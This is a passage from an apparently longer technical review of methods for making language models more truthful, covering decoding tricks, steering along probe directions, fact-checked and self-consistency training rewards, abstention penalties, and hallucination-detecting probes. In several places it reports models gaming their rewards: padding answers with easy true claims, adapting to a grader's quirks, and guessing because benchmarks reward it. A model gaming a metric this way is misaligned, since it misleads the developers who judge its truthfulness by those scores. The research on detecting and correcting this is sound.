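DoLa's result on LLaMA-33B shows why the two columns need separate attention. The combined score rose by 17 points, the largest gain among the four model sizes that Chuang and colleagues tested, but the share of false answers rose too, from 37.5% to 43.6%. With DoLa, the model refused 8.2% of the questions instead of 38.1%, and some of the additional answers it gave were false. For example, without DoLa it declined to comment on the effects of red shoes, but with DoLa it wrote that they make it harder to hide. DoLa therefore made the model more useful overall, but worse for a developer who wanted fewer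 falsehoods.

Li and colleagues found the opposite trade-off, in which a stronger intervention made the model decline to answer more often. They also compared their method with the simple alternative of putting example questions and answers in the prompt. On LLaMA-7B, 49.5% of answers were true and informative with the examples, compared with 43.5% with the intervention and 51.4% with both.

They had found the directions on one part of TruthfulQA and tested them on another, so the model might have learned the benchmark's style. To check, they used the same directions on other question sets. The model's accuracy at ranking a true answer above a plausible false one rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on real search queries and from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia. Some of the improvement carried over, but much less than the TruthfulQA figures would suggest.

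### Sun's controlled study

Instruction-tuned models score much higher even without any intervention. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave true and informative answers to 61.1% of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 76.1%. Sun tested 15 methods on five models of 1 to 70 billion weights, one of them a base model, using the benchmarks TruthfulQA, HaluEval and TriviaQA.

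The methods included learned adapters, which are small networks trained to adjust a model's calculations. Sun trained them on HaluEval so that they could not memorise TruthfulQA. The main comparison used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 100 questions:

| Method | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding (always the most probable token) | 66% | 69% | 59% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.3 | not given | not given | 61% |
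| DoLa, best of seven settings | 65% | 67% | 58% |
| Contrastive decoding | 93% | 61% | 57% |
| Inference-time intervention, best of three strengths | 68% | 65% | 56% |
| TRACE-LD, the best learned adapter | 68% | 72% | 60% |
| Self-critique (the model revises its own answer) | 75% | 83% | 71% |

None of the methods that adjust hidden states or token scores beat a small change in temperature, which costs nothing.

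Sun correctly concludes that no token-level method gave a statistically significant improvement on the full 817 questions, but only two methods were run on all of them. The temperature change gained 1.0 point and TRACE-LD lost 2.0, and either difference could be due to chance. DoLa, contrastive decoding and inference-time intervention were tested only on the 100 questions. The 95% interval for TRACE-LD was about 3 points either way on 817 questions, and a similar interval on 100 questions would be about 9 points either way. The smaller test could therefore have missed a gain of several points, though probably not one as large as those reported for the older models.

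Other tests of DoLa had similar results. When Nguyen and colleagues ran it for comparison on their four instruction-tuned models, it raised the share of true TruthfulQA answers by 0.0 to 0.9 percentage points. *Steering off Course* (2025) found DoLa and two other steering methods "extremely brittle across models and tasks".

The choice of grader mattered more than most of the methods did. Sun had language models grade the same TRACE-LD answers in three ways:

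- Llama-3.3-70B with its default instructions put the adapter 1 point above ordinary decoding.
- The same grader with a scoring rubric put it 3 points below.
- Qwen-235B put it 21 points below.

The answers were the same each time, so at most one of these figures can be right. A developer who had used only the first grader would have reported a small success. By the earlier formula, the graders must have passed different shares of the true or false answers, and this difference magnified the effect of the adapter's changes to the answers.

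Contrastive decoding can raise the truth score by making a model's answers less informative. As Sun increased the weight of the subtraction from 0.1 to 2.0, true answers rose from 84% to 93%, but informative ones fell from 76% to 42%, and answers that were both fell from 66% to 40%. The 66% at the smallest weight is above the 59% for ordinary decoding in the main comparison, so a light subtraction may have helped a little, though with so few questions it may also have been luck.

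Sun examined 2,946 tokens to find out why TRACE-LD had so little effect. The adapter had changed 15.3% of them, and more than half of the changes were to function words such as "the". It was changing words throughout the text instead of correcting the few that determine whether an answer is true.

Sun also argues that earlier gains came partly from training on test data. An adapter trained on data that overlapped with TruthfulQA gained 7.5 points, compared with 1.0 for one trained on HaluEval. But in a second experiment with the same overlap of about 27%, the adapter lost 1.5 points, so it isn't clear how much of the gain the overlap explains.

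The study has other limits. Its single author rewrote DoLa and inference-time intervention because the official DoLa code doesn't support Llama-3, and a mistake in the rewriting could have weakened either method. Language models did the grading. All five models are open and now old, and developers of current chatbots haven't published comparable tests. Even so, the study is good evidence that the large gains of 2023 don't automatically transfer to models with further training.

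### Reasoning before answering

Sun got better results by asking a model to reason step by step before it answered. This changes the prompt but not the decoding. The method uses the model's own conclusion after further computation as a proxy for truth, and requires no labels or access to hidden states.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary decoding | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA | 61.1% | 73.0% | +12.0 |
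| Llama-3-8B, HaluEval | 36.6% | 56.0% | +19.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 75.6% | 81.2% | +5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 76.1% | 75.5% | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HaluEval | 39.0% | 68.5% | +29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 62.8% | 78.8% | +16.0 |

Four of the six pairings gained between 5.6 and 19.4 points, but Qwen2.5-7B lost slightly on TruthfulQA and gained far more on HaluEval.

A grader might score longer answers higher even if they were no more accurate. To test this, Sun prompted Llama-3-8B to think briefly and reply in one or two sentences. Its answers were less than half as long as with ordinary decoding, and 75% were both true and informative. When the model answered first and explained afterwards, it scored 59.5%, slightly less than with no explanation. This suggests that the written steps help the model reach its answer. Villuri and colleagues similarly found that reasoning at length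 raised a small model's accuracy on logic from 50% to 90%.

The reasoning prompt's 12-point gain on TruthfulQA may still be an overestimate, because Sun measured it on only 200 questions. Self-critique gained 12.5 points on those questions but only 3.1 on all 817, where it corrected 68 answers and spoiled 43. That was the only significant gain on the full set, and nobody knows how much the reasoning prompt's gain would have shrunk there.

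Reasoning prompts also helped less where a model was already accurate. A starting score of 90% rose by only 2 points. Many current chatbots already reason before they answer, so telling them to will probably help little.

### Whether the best probe gives the best steering direction

Steering means adding a vector to the hidden states, as Li and colleagues did with the heads' outputs. Their results suggest that the direction of the most accurate probe may not be the best one to steer along. Steering LLaMA-7B along the directions of the fitted probes raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 34.8%, while steering along the differences between the means raised it to 42.3%. A random direction gave 31.2%. Marks and Tegmark had a similar result when they changed a model's verdicts about Spanish words.

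Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, tested a whole range of directions between these two. With Δ**μ** for the difference between the means and **Σ** for the covariance matrix, as before, each direction in the range is proportional to

(**Σ** + λ**I**)⁻¹ Δ**μ**

where **I** is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If λ is small, the formula corrects fully for other properties that vary along with truth. If λ is very large, the correction disappears and only Δ**μ** is left.

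Suppose that fame has a variance of 3 in the earlier example, where truth changes only the first of two numbers and a city's fame changes both. The formula then gives a direction proportional to (3 + λ, −3). At λ = 0 this is (1, −1), which classifies perfectly, but half of the change it makes lowers the second number, which truth doesn't affect. At λ = 3 the direction is (2, −1), and as λ grows it approaches (1, 0), which changes only truth but classifies badly.

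To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted each one's strength until all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They then measured how much each direction raised the probability of a true TruthfulQA answer relative to the most probable false one.

| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the best probe | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.968 |
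| Its steering effect, as a share of the mean difference's | 21% | 25% | 64% |
| The same, with matched texts | 29% | 19% | 130% |

In the main test, the steering prompts contained an instruction that was not in the text used to train the probes. Using the same wording for probing and steering made little difference in two models. In Gemma, it made the best probe's direction steer better than the mean difference, mostly because the mean difference lost two-thirds of its effect. Even in Gemma, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe's direction was. The best directions for probing and steering also differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment).

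The effects were modest. At the chosen strength, the mean difference typically multiplied the ratio of the true answer's probability to the best false answer's by 1.4 to 1.8. That changes the model's answer only if the two probabilities were already close, and Sadeghi and Becker didn't measure how often the answer changed. They also found and tested the directions only on TruthfulQA.

### From a readable signal to a better answer

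A model can therefore have a clear truth signal that a developer cannot use to correct it. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), a linear probe on a model's hidden states detected whether its arithmetic reasoning was correct, but steering along the probe's direction brought no consistent improvement. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found the same with medical errors. Erasing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, which suggests that the model was using the signal, but strengthening it did not fix the errors. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe read the truth perfectly from a model that never stated it in the test, but small pushes along the probe's direction had no consistent effect.

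A truth direction may record whether the text so far is true. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a model gives right answers more probability after true statements than after false ones, so adding the direction may have a similar effect to starting the model with a reliable text. That would help a base model, which imitates both reliable and unreliable writers, more than an instruction-tuned model, which already tends to write like a reliable one. The direction also carries no information about the particular question, so it cannot supply a fact that the model doesn't have. This would explain the large gains on older models and the small gains on newer ones, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

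This weakens the tractability argument where it moves from reading to correcting. A probe with an AUC of 0.96 gives a developer a reason to try steering, but she then has to measure whether the answers become more truthful. The probe may be more useful for deciding when the model should abstain, since that requires only a reliable reading.

Sadeghi and Becker also steered models towards "unknown", using 4,000 questions about little-known facts. They asked each question six times. When all six answers were wrong, they called the first one uncertain if the model seldom repeated it and confident if it nearly always did.

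| Change in abstentions (percentage points) | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |

Steering thus replaced many uncertain errors with admissions of ignorance, with a small loss of correct answers. It rarely corrected an error, even when the model had given the right answer in another attempt. Almost all the confident errors, which are the hardest for users to notice, remained.

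## Training on checked facts and on the model's own consistency

Since steering left almost all the confident errors in place, a developer may prefer to train the model further so that it writes fewer false claims. To do this, she needs a proxy for truth that can score thousands of answers cheaply. She can check the model's claims against an outside source, or check whether the model gives the same answer each time it is asked a question.

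### Two proxies in one experiment

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, tried both proxies on the same questions. Their models, versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, are long obsolete, but the design makes the proxies easy to compare. They wanted to do without human graders, because a professional fact-checker needs about nine minutes to check one short biography. Their method has four steps:

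1. **Sampling.** The model writes several answers to each question, at a temperature high enough to make them differ. There were ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions.
2. **Scoring.** GPT-3.5 splits each answer into single claims. Each claim gets a score between 0 and 1, and the answer's score is the average.
3. **Pairing.** Any two answers to the same question form a pair, and the one with the higher score counts as the preferred answer. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so 296 people give up to 13,320.
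4. **Preference optimisation.** Training makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones.

The two proxies differ only in how they score a claim. The first uses the FActScore procedure, in which a small fact-checking model classifies the claim as supported (1) or unsupported (0) by the relevant Wikipedia article.

For the second, GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, so that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama-1 answers the question 20 times, and a program groups the answers that match. The score is the share of answers in the largest group. If 17 of the 20 answers are "cello", the claim scores 0.85. The question has to be precise, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might split the answers between the cello and basketball, lowering the score even if the model knows which instrument he plays.

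This second score doesn't depend on the answer in the claim. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the violin" leads to the same question and would also score 0.85. The proxy therefore favours claims on matters where the model has a settled answer, even if the claim contradicts that answer. In practice the claim will usually match it, since a model that nearly always answers "cello" will seldom write "violin".

For the last step, Tian and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It measures how far training has changed the probability of each answer:

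*r*(answer) = β log(new probability / original probability)

and then minimises, over all pairs,

−log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

where σ is the function that turns a probe's score into a probability. Before training both values of *r* are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose that training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the difference between the two values is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

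The formula uses only the order of the two scores, so a proxy can be a poor measure of truthfulness and still work, as long as it usually ranks the more accurate answer higher.

### What each proxy achieved

The table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per answer, and the error rate. "Baseline" is a model trained to imitate all the sampled answers, good and bad.

| | Biographies: right / wrong | Error rate | Medicine: right / wrong | Error rate |
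|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, baseline | 13.8 / 12.2 | 43.2% | 10.8 / 6.3 | 37.0% |
| Llama-1, Wikipedia proxy | 14.8 / 3.8 | 18.8% | 10.9 / 4.5 | 29.3% |
| Llama-1, confidence proxy | 10.6 / 2.9 | 21.7% | 12.3 / 6.9 | 35.8% |
| Llama-2, baseline | 12.2 / 5.2 | 29.9% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 36.5% |
| Llama-2, Wikipedia proxy | 17.1 / 2.0 | 10.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 21.7% |
| Llama-2, confidence proxy | 11.3 / 2.1 | 15.4% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 29.6% |

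With the Wikipedia proxy, the models made fewer wrong claims and more right ones in all four comparisons. They also had lower error rates than the same models with DoLa or inference-time intervention.

The confidence proxy did nearly as well on biographies, but Llama-1 then wrote only about half as many claims as before, so part of the gain came from making fewer claims. On medical questions, Llama-1 made slightly more wrong claims than the baseline did, and its error rate fell by about a point only because it also made more correct ones. The Llama-2 figures are less direct evidence about self-consistency because Llama-1 supplied the 20 answers there too, so Llama-2 was learning from another model's confidence.

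Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to train the models and to test them, which risks rewarding false answers that FActScore counts as correct. So they also hired people to check answers from Llama-1 before and after training with the Wikipedia proxy. For biographies, the share of correct claims rose 26 points by the human count and 25 by FActScore. For medicine, it rose 18 points by the human count and 27 by FActScore. The human checks confirmed an improvement in both areas, but FActScore overstated it by about half on medical questions.

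The human checkers worked from the same Wikipedia articles, however, so they could catch the program's mistakes but not Wikipedia's.

### Keeping long answers detailed and relevant

DPO trains the model on pairs that the developer prepares once. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers during training, and a grader scores them. The model usually learns more this way, but it also has more chances to find answers that score well without being good.

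Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, applied online training to long answers to address a weakness of models trained to reason at length. Reasoning had helped with short questions in most of Sun's tests, but on six sets of questions that call for long answers, DeepSeek-R1's hallucination rate was 10 points higher than that of DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning step. Chen and colleagues suspect that developers trained such models mainly on mathematics and programming and neglected facts.

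In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A grader that only checks whether claims are true would give this answer an excellent score.

They therefore built a reward from three parts:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*

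*T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number of those claims that a web search supports. *B* is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Suppose one answer has 10 claims, all supported, and another has 50 claims, 45 of them supported. On precision alone, the short answer scores higher, at 10/11 = 0.91 against 45/51 = 0.88. With λ = 0.1, the detail term adds 0.24 to the short answer's score and 0.38 to the long one's, so the long answer scores higher despite its five unsupported claims. λ therefore determines how many errors the developer accepts in exchange for more information.

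For each question, the model wrote four answers, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average. Chen and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B and several versions of the reward:

| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Judge prefers it to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
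| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

Precision was highest, at 74.5%, for the answers that the judge rated lowest, because the model had padded them with true but less relevant statements. The relevance term mostly corrected this.

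The number of supported claims rose under the precision reward, even though that reward could have favored very short answers. The "+ 1" in the formula may be part of the reason, since a single supported claim earns only 1/2 while ten earn 10/11. Chen and colleagues chose precision and relevance for their main model and set λ to zero, so the term they had designed to protect detail did not contribute to their main result.

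That model made about half as many unsupported claims per answer as the original. This is better evidence that truthfulness improved than the rise in precision, because a model can also raise its precision by adding easy truths. Training the same model with DPO gave almost the same precision, 67.8%, but the judge preferred the resulting answers only 37.8% of the time.

No person checked any of these answers. Training and testing used different implementations of the same grader, VeriScore, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have adapted to the grader's quirks. Some of the 23-point gain in precision could therefore come from unsupported claims that VeriScore accepts more easily.

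*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a similar approach. It scores answers against a checklist of facts that the developers compile before training, and adds smaller rewards for general quality, correct format and brevity.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model that doesn't know an answer can avoid a falsehood by abstaining, but most tests don't reward it for doing so. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student whose answer has probability *p* of being right expects *p* points for writing it down and none for leaving a blank, so she should always guess, even at a stranger's birthday, where *p* is 1/365.

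Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth may give a little. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their benchmark scores, so they will tend to keep the versions that guess.

The remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues set it by choosing a threshold *t*, the confidence above which the model ought to answer. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score from answering is then

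*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Multiplying out gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, and the *pt* terms cancel to leave *p* > *t*. So answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

Take *t* = 0.75, which makes the penalty 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model with a confidence of 0.6 expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. Under right-or-wrong grading it would have expected +0.6 and should have answered. With a confidence of 0.8 it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer under either rule. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip.)

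This derivation does not determine what *t* should be. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, point out that making up an acronym's meaning does less harm than making up a lift's capacity limit. They propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that the same model can guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high.

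To see what this changes, they gave four leading models of 2025 the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, a model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it abstained. Under ordinary grading the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the penalty, the safeguard improved the score of every model at every penalty. (With a penalty of zero the models instead picked the better of their two answers, so that case tests a different procedure.)

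Stating the penalty wasn't enough by itself. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Either they were overconfident, or they answered even when their confidence was low.

### Training with a separate reward for abstention

If Kalai and colleagues are right, changing the reward in training should change how often a model guesses. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested this by training a model with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A penalty of 1 corresponds to *t* = 0.5. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including abstentions.

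As in the work of Chen and colleagues, training compares each answer with others to the same question. Suppose the model answers four times, once correctly, once with "I don't know" and twice wrongly. The rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −1, with an average of −0.25. The abstention is above average, so training makes it more probable. If two answers had been right and one wrong, the average would have been +0.25 and training would have made the abstention less probable. This training encourages abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, as a threshold of 50% requires, without anyone having to specify how confident the model should be.

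Under the two-way reward, an abstention and a wrong answer score the same, so training has no reason to favour the abstention.

The model was Llama-3.1-8B. It trained on questions from one benchmark, CRAG, and the figures are averages over that benchmark and three others.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| With retrieved documents: before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With retrieved documents: two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
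| With retrieved documents: three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| From memory: before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| From memory: two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| From memory: three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

This strongly supports the guessing argument, because only the reward differed. Answering from memory, the model trained with the two-way reward became more accurate but also gave more false answers than before training. *Incentives or Ontology?* had objected that incentives don't connect a model to the world, and the last row supports this in one respect. With the three-way reward, the model learned to abstain on most of the questions it would have got wrong, but it gave no more right answers than before.

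The model abstained on only 2.7% of grade-school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training. This suggests that it had not simply learned to refuse often. Its accuracy on these problems rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. An older method has the model answer each training question 256 times and, if no answer is right, teaches it to reply "I don't know". A model trained that way abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics problems.

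The learned caution carried over less well to MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. With retrieved documents, the model trained with the three-way reward answered 15.0% of the questions correctly and 15.9% incorrectly. A model that answered only when it was more likely than not to be right should have given more right answers than wrong ones.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, *a*. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the expected reward for answering with confidence *p* is 2*p* − 1, which exceeds *a* when *p* is greater than (1 + *a*)/2.

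| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 is best. But they compare the models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same scoring rule as that reward. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the model in the second row would score 56.6 − 58.2 = −1.6 and the model in the third row 50.5 − 47.4 = 3.1. The best reward depends on how much harm an error does, which depends on how the model is used.

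Grading was easier in these experiments than it is for VeriScore, because the answers were short and could be checked against an answer key. The trained model's rate of wrong answers on CRAG ranged from 18.2% to 20.2% across three judge models, so the result hardly depends on the choice of judge.

### Training a model to agree with itself

All the rewards since the Wikipedia proxy have relied on an answer key or a search engine. Other researchers have tried to train models using only the models' own judgments. GRATH, a 2024 method, has a model write one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, trains it by DPO to prefer the correct one, and repeats the process with the improved model. The proxy for truth is whatever answer the model generates as correct.

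Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a more elaborate method called internal coherence maximisation. They start with a list of questions, each with a proposed answer, and look for the set of "true" and "false" labels that fits together best according to the model. The score of a set of labels is

α × Σ log P(label of one example | all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

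To compute the first term, a program shows the model every example but one, with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the remaining label. It repeats this for each example and adds the logarithms of these probabilities. Each label is easy to predict from the rest if the labels follow a rule that the model recognises, but not if they were assigned at random.

This term alone has a trivial solution, because labels are also easy to predict if they are all "true". To rule this out, the second term counts pairs of labels that cannot both be right, such as "true" for two different answers to the same sum.

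The second term has little weight in the score, though. Wen and colleagues usually began with α = 50. If the probability of one label then falls from 0.9 to 0.8, that lowers the score by 50 × 0.118 = 5.9 points, more than a contradiction does. They found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so their program also repairs these directly.

No computer could try every combination of labels for thousands of examples, so the program starts with about eight random labels and then labels one example at a time. It chooses the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from a bad start, and it can revisit earlier labels. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell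 only moderately.

Finally, Wen and colleagues trained the model on the labels it had produced and tested how well it judged new answers:

| Source of the training labels | TruthfulQA | Solutions to school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 92.0% | 78.1% |
| Internal coherence maximisation | 90.9% | 77.0% |
| Majority vote of ten answers from GPT-4o | 81.9% | 75.1% |

Contrast-consistent search, the label-free probe, reached 63.0% and 67.0% on the same tasks. Wen and colleagues write that they at first thought their results were too good to be true. They repeated the work after deleting the labels from the file, and one of them independently reproduced the results with different code.

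The TruthfulQA result still needs some caution. The model judged ready-made answers rather than writing its own. Turner and Namjoo and colleagues showed that the wording of those answers gives clues to which are correct, and labels that followed such clues would also be coherent. The model may also have seen the benchmark during pretraining, which Wen and colleagues could not check because Llama's training data is not public.

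Wen and colleagues also used internal coherence maximisation in training a version of the chatbot Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on labels from the method, and the resulting assistant matched, on average, one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model scored both assistants' answers, so the result is better evidence of which answers score well than of which are true.

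### How a consistent misconception passes

A model trained on many pages that claim people use only 10% of their brains will repeat the claim nearly every time. If it does so in 19 of 20 samples, the confidence proxy gives the claim a score of 0.95. Internal coherence maximisation doesn't prevent this error either. "People use only 10% of their brains" and "most of the brain lies idle" support each other, and both conflict with "people use all of their brains". Labelling the first two true and the third false creates no contradiction, and a model that has learned the myth will easily predict each label from the other two.

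A small calculation shows what training on consistency does in such cases. Suppose each of 100 questions has one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. The model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70 of them, and the wrong answer 60% of the time on the other 30. Suppose training then makes it always give its more frequent answer.

| | Right answers to the 70 questions | Right answers to the 30 questions | All 100 |
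|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| After training | 70 | 0 | 70 |

Training has raised the model's overall truthfulness from 54% to 70% without any outside information. But the model now gives the wrong answer to the 30 questions every time. Before training, someone who asked one of them twice might have noticed that the answers differed. Now the model is perfectly consistent on every question, so its consistency no longer helps to tell right answers from wrong ones.

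*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in general terms. It treats debate between models, internal coherence maximisation and related methods as ways of finding the behaviour that is jointly most probable under the pretrained model. It proves that such training succeeds when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generates the right answers, but the proof does not cover cases where the pretrained model is wrong.

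How often a model is consistent but wrong depends on the subject. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so a consistency check would have exposed the error. But when it counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" ten times, it answered 2 or 3 every time, so it must have given one of these wrong numbers at least five times. After training with the confidence proxy, Llama-1 was still wrong in 22% of its claims about people and 36% of its claims about medicine. Wei and colleagues found that before they trained Llama-3.1-8B, a large share of its answers were false at every level of confidence, including the highest.

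These figures are not general rates, but they fit a pattern. Consistency checks expose details that a model makes up afresh each time, but miss errors that it has learned. One of Wen and colleagues' own checks suggests the same. When they put labelled examples in a model's prompt, the model judged new answers better with labels from their method than with labels that had equally many random errors. They suspect that their labels fit the model's own understanding more closely. If so, many of the mistakes in those labels are ones the model already makes, and training on them would make those mistakes harder to correct.

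Choosing labels for coherence can also produce labels that track the wrong concept. Wen and colleagues imagined a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and used the method to label which of two poems is better. It did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. For factual questions, the danger is that "commonly said" is as prominent in the model as "true", which is close to Farquhar and colleagues' warning. Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability addresses that warning, but it does so only where truth is the concept that makes the labels easiest to predict.

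### What people must agree on first

To train a model on checked facts, developers have to choose a source, such as Wikipedia, web search results or an answer key. They have to decide when the source supports a claim and what to do when it doesn't mention the claim. If the model may abstain, they also have to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer. People can disagree about any of these choices, but the choices are visible. Someone who finds a mistake in the answer key can correct it, and the developers can retrain the model.

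Training on consistency seems to require much less. Almost everyone accepts that two incompatible answers cannot both be true. Developers also need a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing, and the choice of rule can affect the results. When Tian and colleagues replaced simple word matching with GPT-3.5's judgment of whether two answers agreed, the trained models mostly did worse.

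But the process also assumes that the pretrained model is mostly right about the subject. Most of what the model has learned comes from its training text, so the developer is still relying on an outside source. For this reason, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* calls the whole process semi-supervised, although the last stage uses no labels. The source is now a large collection of web pages instead of an encyclopedia, and nobody can look up the entry that led the model to a given answer.

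Neither approach needs a definition of truth, but they treat vague claims differently. Internal coherence maximisation, like contrast-consistent search, has to label "a man of 180 cm is tall" true or false, and it will assign whichever label fits the usage the model has learned. A grader with a source can at least record that the source doesn't settle the matter.

The evidence favours training on a reliable source where one exists. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, this gave a lower error rate than training on consistency in all four comparisons, and the models lost no correct claims. Consistency is more useful where no source covers the claims, especially for deciding when a model should abstain, as in the two-answer safeguard. Even then, people have to check some of the answers by other means. Wen and colleagues would also have people confirm that the model has understood the concept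 as its developers intended.

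## Using a probe as the training reward

Checking every claim against a source makes training expensive, and consistency doesn't reveal the errors a model has learned. A probe might avoid both problems. The developer would pay for fact-checking once, fit a probe to the verdicts, and then use the probe to score as many answers as training needs. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Features as Rewards* at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Their experiment is the fullest test so far of the argument that signals in hidden states make truthfulness tractable.

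### Finding false details in long answers

In a long answer, the probe first has to find the false claims. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had already built probes that do this while a model writes. They collected answers to questions from LongFact and from LongFact++, a much larger set they created. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the names, dates, citations and similar details in the answers, searched the web for each one, and labelled it.

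The basic probe is a logistic regression applied to each token's hidden state. A detail's score is the highest score of any token in it, because often only part of a detail is wrong. For example, if a model writes "born in 2002" about someone born in 2001, only the end of the phrase is wrong.

For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies between samples. Training small additions to the model's weights along with the probe raised the AUC to 0.90, but with the cut-off set to flag 10% of correct details, this version detected only 72% of the hallucinated ones. Obeso and colleagues also had a model stop and abstain whenever the probe's score rose too high, and found that a worthwhile reduction in false answers meant losing about half of the correct ones. Because the probe is meant to detect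 false details, it may miss errors that wrongly link two real things, such as crediting a real theorem to the wrong mathematician.

A probe fitted to one model worked nearly as well on text written by another model, with an AUC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A model therefore computes much of the signal the probe uses just by reading an answer, so a developer can use one model's hidden states to judge another's text. Prasad and colleagues rely on this transfer.

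### From a flagged claim to a reward

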